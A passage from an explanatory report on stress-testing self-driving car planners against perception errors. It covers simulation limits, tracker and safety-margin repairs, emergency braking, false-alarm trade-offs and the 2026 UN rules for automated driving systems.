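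A developer should therefore test any failure from the Five AI search again with reactive traffic, and record how hard the other drivers brake. The planner may have made a dangerous turn even if an oncoming driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, and a simulated driver who always reacts in time can hide that mistake. *AETHER* does not establish whether its traffic behaves like real drivers.

The generated sensor data can also cause failures. Its quality falls as the car moves away from the recorded path, so the testbed marks moments as trustworthy only while the planner's detector remains accurate enough. The data remained usable up to 3 metres to the side of the recorded path for the planner UniAD, and up to 2 metres for VAD. Across all drives with reactive traffic, 64% of the at-fault collisions happened at moments marked as trustworthy.

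That mark compares the generated images only with other generated images, from positions on the recorded path. Even at those positions, UniAD's mean average precision was 0.265 on the generated images, against 0.380 on the real ones. A planner can therefore crash at a "trusted" moment partly because its detector works less well in the simulator than on the road.

### Repairs and what they cost

When a search finds a failure, the simplest fix is often to make the tracker keep undetected objects for longer. If the Five AI tracker kept them for two seconds instead of one, a stationary car would stay on its list through a two-second gap in detections. But the error in a braking car's tracked position grows during the gap. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², its tracked position is 3 metres too far ahead after one second and 12 metres after two. The tracker would also keep phantoms for longer. It could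 require several detections before adding a new object, but then real objects would reach the planner later.

Wider safety margins protect against many errors at once, including ones nobody has thought of. In the earlier left-turn example, the 4.5-second requirement was too short to allow for a speed error of 2 m/s. Requiring 5.5 seconds would leave at least 4.8 seconds in reality, enough to complete the 4-second turn.

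The drawback is that the self-driving car waits longer. If oncoming cars pass at random, one every 3 seconds on average, the average wait for a large enough gap rises from about 6 seconds to about 10. In heavier traffic it rises much more, and drivers behind the self-driving car may take risks to get past it.

Developers could also train the planner on imperfect object lists. The planner that Hanselmann and colleagues attacked was trained this way and was still vulnerable. Ordinary training examples contain few of the rare combinations that cause a crash. Developers could add the failing lists found by a search, but they would then need a new search to check that the planner had learned more than those examples. Too many false detections in the training data could also teach the planner to react more slowly to real objects.

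Engineers can also design a controller around the detector's failures. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, model detection as a process that switches at random between states such as "detected" and "missed", with noise in the measurements. They derive a condition that keeps the car's deviation from its target, such as the desired gap to the car ahead, from growing without limit on average. In the simplest version, the deviation shrinks at a rate a while the detector sees the car ahead and grows at a rate b while it doesn't. If detections last D seconds on average and misses last M seconds, the condition becomes

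b/D < a × (1/M − 2b)

Suppose a and b are both 0.5 per second. If misses average 0.5 seconds, detections must average more than 1 second, so the detector can miss the car almost a third of the time. If misses average 0.9 seconds, detections must average more than 9 seconds, and the detector can miss the car only 9% of the time. Once misses average 1 second, no amount of detection between them is enough. The length of the misses therefore matters as well as their total share of the time, as Piazzoni and colleagues also found in their simulations.

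Yan and colleagues apply their method to adaptive cruise control, in which the car only adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. Their guarantee limits the average squared deviation, so rare large deviations are still possible. If the typical (root-mean-square) deviation is 1 metre, for example, a deviation of 10 metres could occur up to 1% of the time. The method also doesn't cover decisions such as whether to turn or wait.

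A separate emergency brake can act when the main planner fails, but it needs its own source of information. If it reads the same object list as the planner, it will also miss any car absent from that list. A self-driving car at 15 m/s needs about 16 metres to stop, assuming a 0.3-second delay and maximum braking, so an independent radar that recognised a stationary car at that distance could still prevent the crash. In a left turn, though, emergency braking may stop the car in the oncoming lane. Heavy rain could affect both systems, so their failures may not be independent.

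### Would safer planners brake for nothing?

A planner designed to guard against every conceivable error will often brake when the road is clear, which can also cause crashes. For example, a new rule might prevent one crash per million trips but cause needless hard braking once every hundred trips, or 10,000 times for each crash prevented. If one in 5,000 of these braking events led to a rear-end collision, the rule would cause two collisions for every crash it prevented.

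The objection is strongest for very specific failures like the Five AI left turn, where a general safety margin large enough to rule out every such failure could make the self-driving car almost unusable. The objection is much weaker when the perception system misses another car for two or three seconds, since real detectors are known to make that kind of error.

Suppressing false alarms can also be dangerous. In the Tempe crash, Uber's precaution against them delayed braking by a second. Some repairs may avoid the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms. For example, Uber's engineers could have kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, which would not have made the car brake more on a clear road.

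Better information can sometimes reduce needless braking without a large increase in missed danger. In simulated drives, Pham Cong and colleagues' method caused 3.07 unnecessary hard brakes per drive, against 3.97 for the full high-resolution analysis, though even three would be far too many for a passenger car. It also missed slightly fewer situations that required braking (0.28 per drive, against 0.33), but that difference was not statistically significant. On recorded drives, the method was right more often when it braked (64% of the time, against 55%) but detected fewer of the situations that required braking (65%, against 68%).

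A test can also make excessive braking look harmless. *AETHER* doesn't count a collision as the planner's fault if a faster vehicle hits the self-driving car from behind, and its reactive vehicles brake when something blocks them. So a planner that kept stopping for objects that weren't there could appear safe. Developers should report unnecessary hard braking separately from collisions, and measure it on ordinary drives as well as on the failures they are trying to fix.

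Searching for these failures is useful even when a developer decides not to protect the car against a particular one. Until someone finds a failure, the developer can't estimate how likely it is or choose between a specific repair, a wider safety margin and accepting the risk.

### What the UN rules ask for

In June 2026, a UN forum approved global rules for self-driving vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials to show that the vehicle drives at least as well as a competent human driver. They must also have an audited safety management system, prove that their test environments are credible, and monitor the vehicles after release.

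The rules consist of two texts, which GlobalAutoRegs, an online database of vehicle regulations, lists as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The first governs vehicle approval under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. It is not yet in force. The official notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month.

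The rules focus on the whole vehicle. The technical regulation requires a safety case, a documented argument that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A leader of the drafting group said that both texts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

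A high perception score can therefore be part of the evidence, but it can't replace evidence about how the complete car drives. The same presumably applies to a worst-case search, which a manufacturer could use to argue that the planner tolerates certain errors. Without fixed tests, however, two manufacturers may examine their planners with very different thoroughness, and the result depends on how critically the assessor reads the argument.

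Assessors can also run their own tests. Under a European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, they would choose scenarios based on the system's features, the conditions it is designed for and the claims in the safety case, and could run some of these tests in simulation. If a manufacturer claims that its car can safely turn left with imperfect perception, an assessor could ask to see that turn with the oncoming car missing from the object list for two seconds.

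The comparison with a human driver is also open to interpretation. A proposed clarification to the guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes a "competent and careful human driver" as a general concept. Manufacturers would be asked to explain how they apply it, with no one approach presumed to be better. A careful driver who loses sight of an oncoming car behind a van normally waits before turning, and a manufacturer could test whether its planner does the same when a car disappears from its list of objects.
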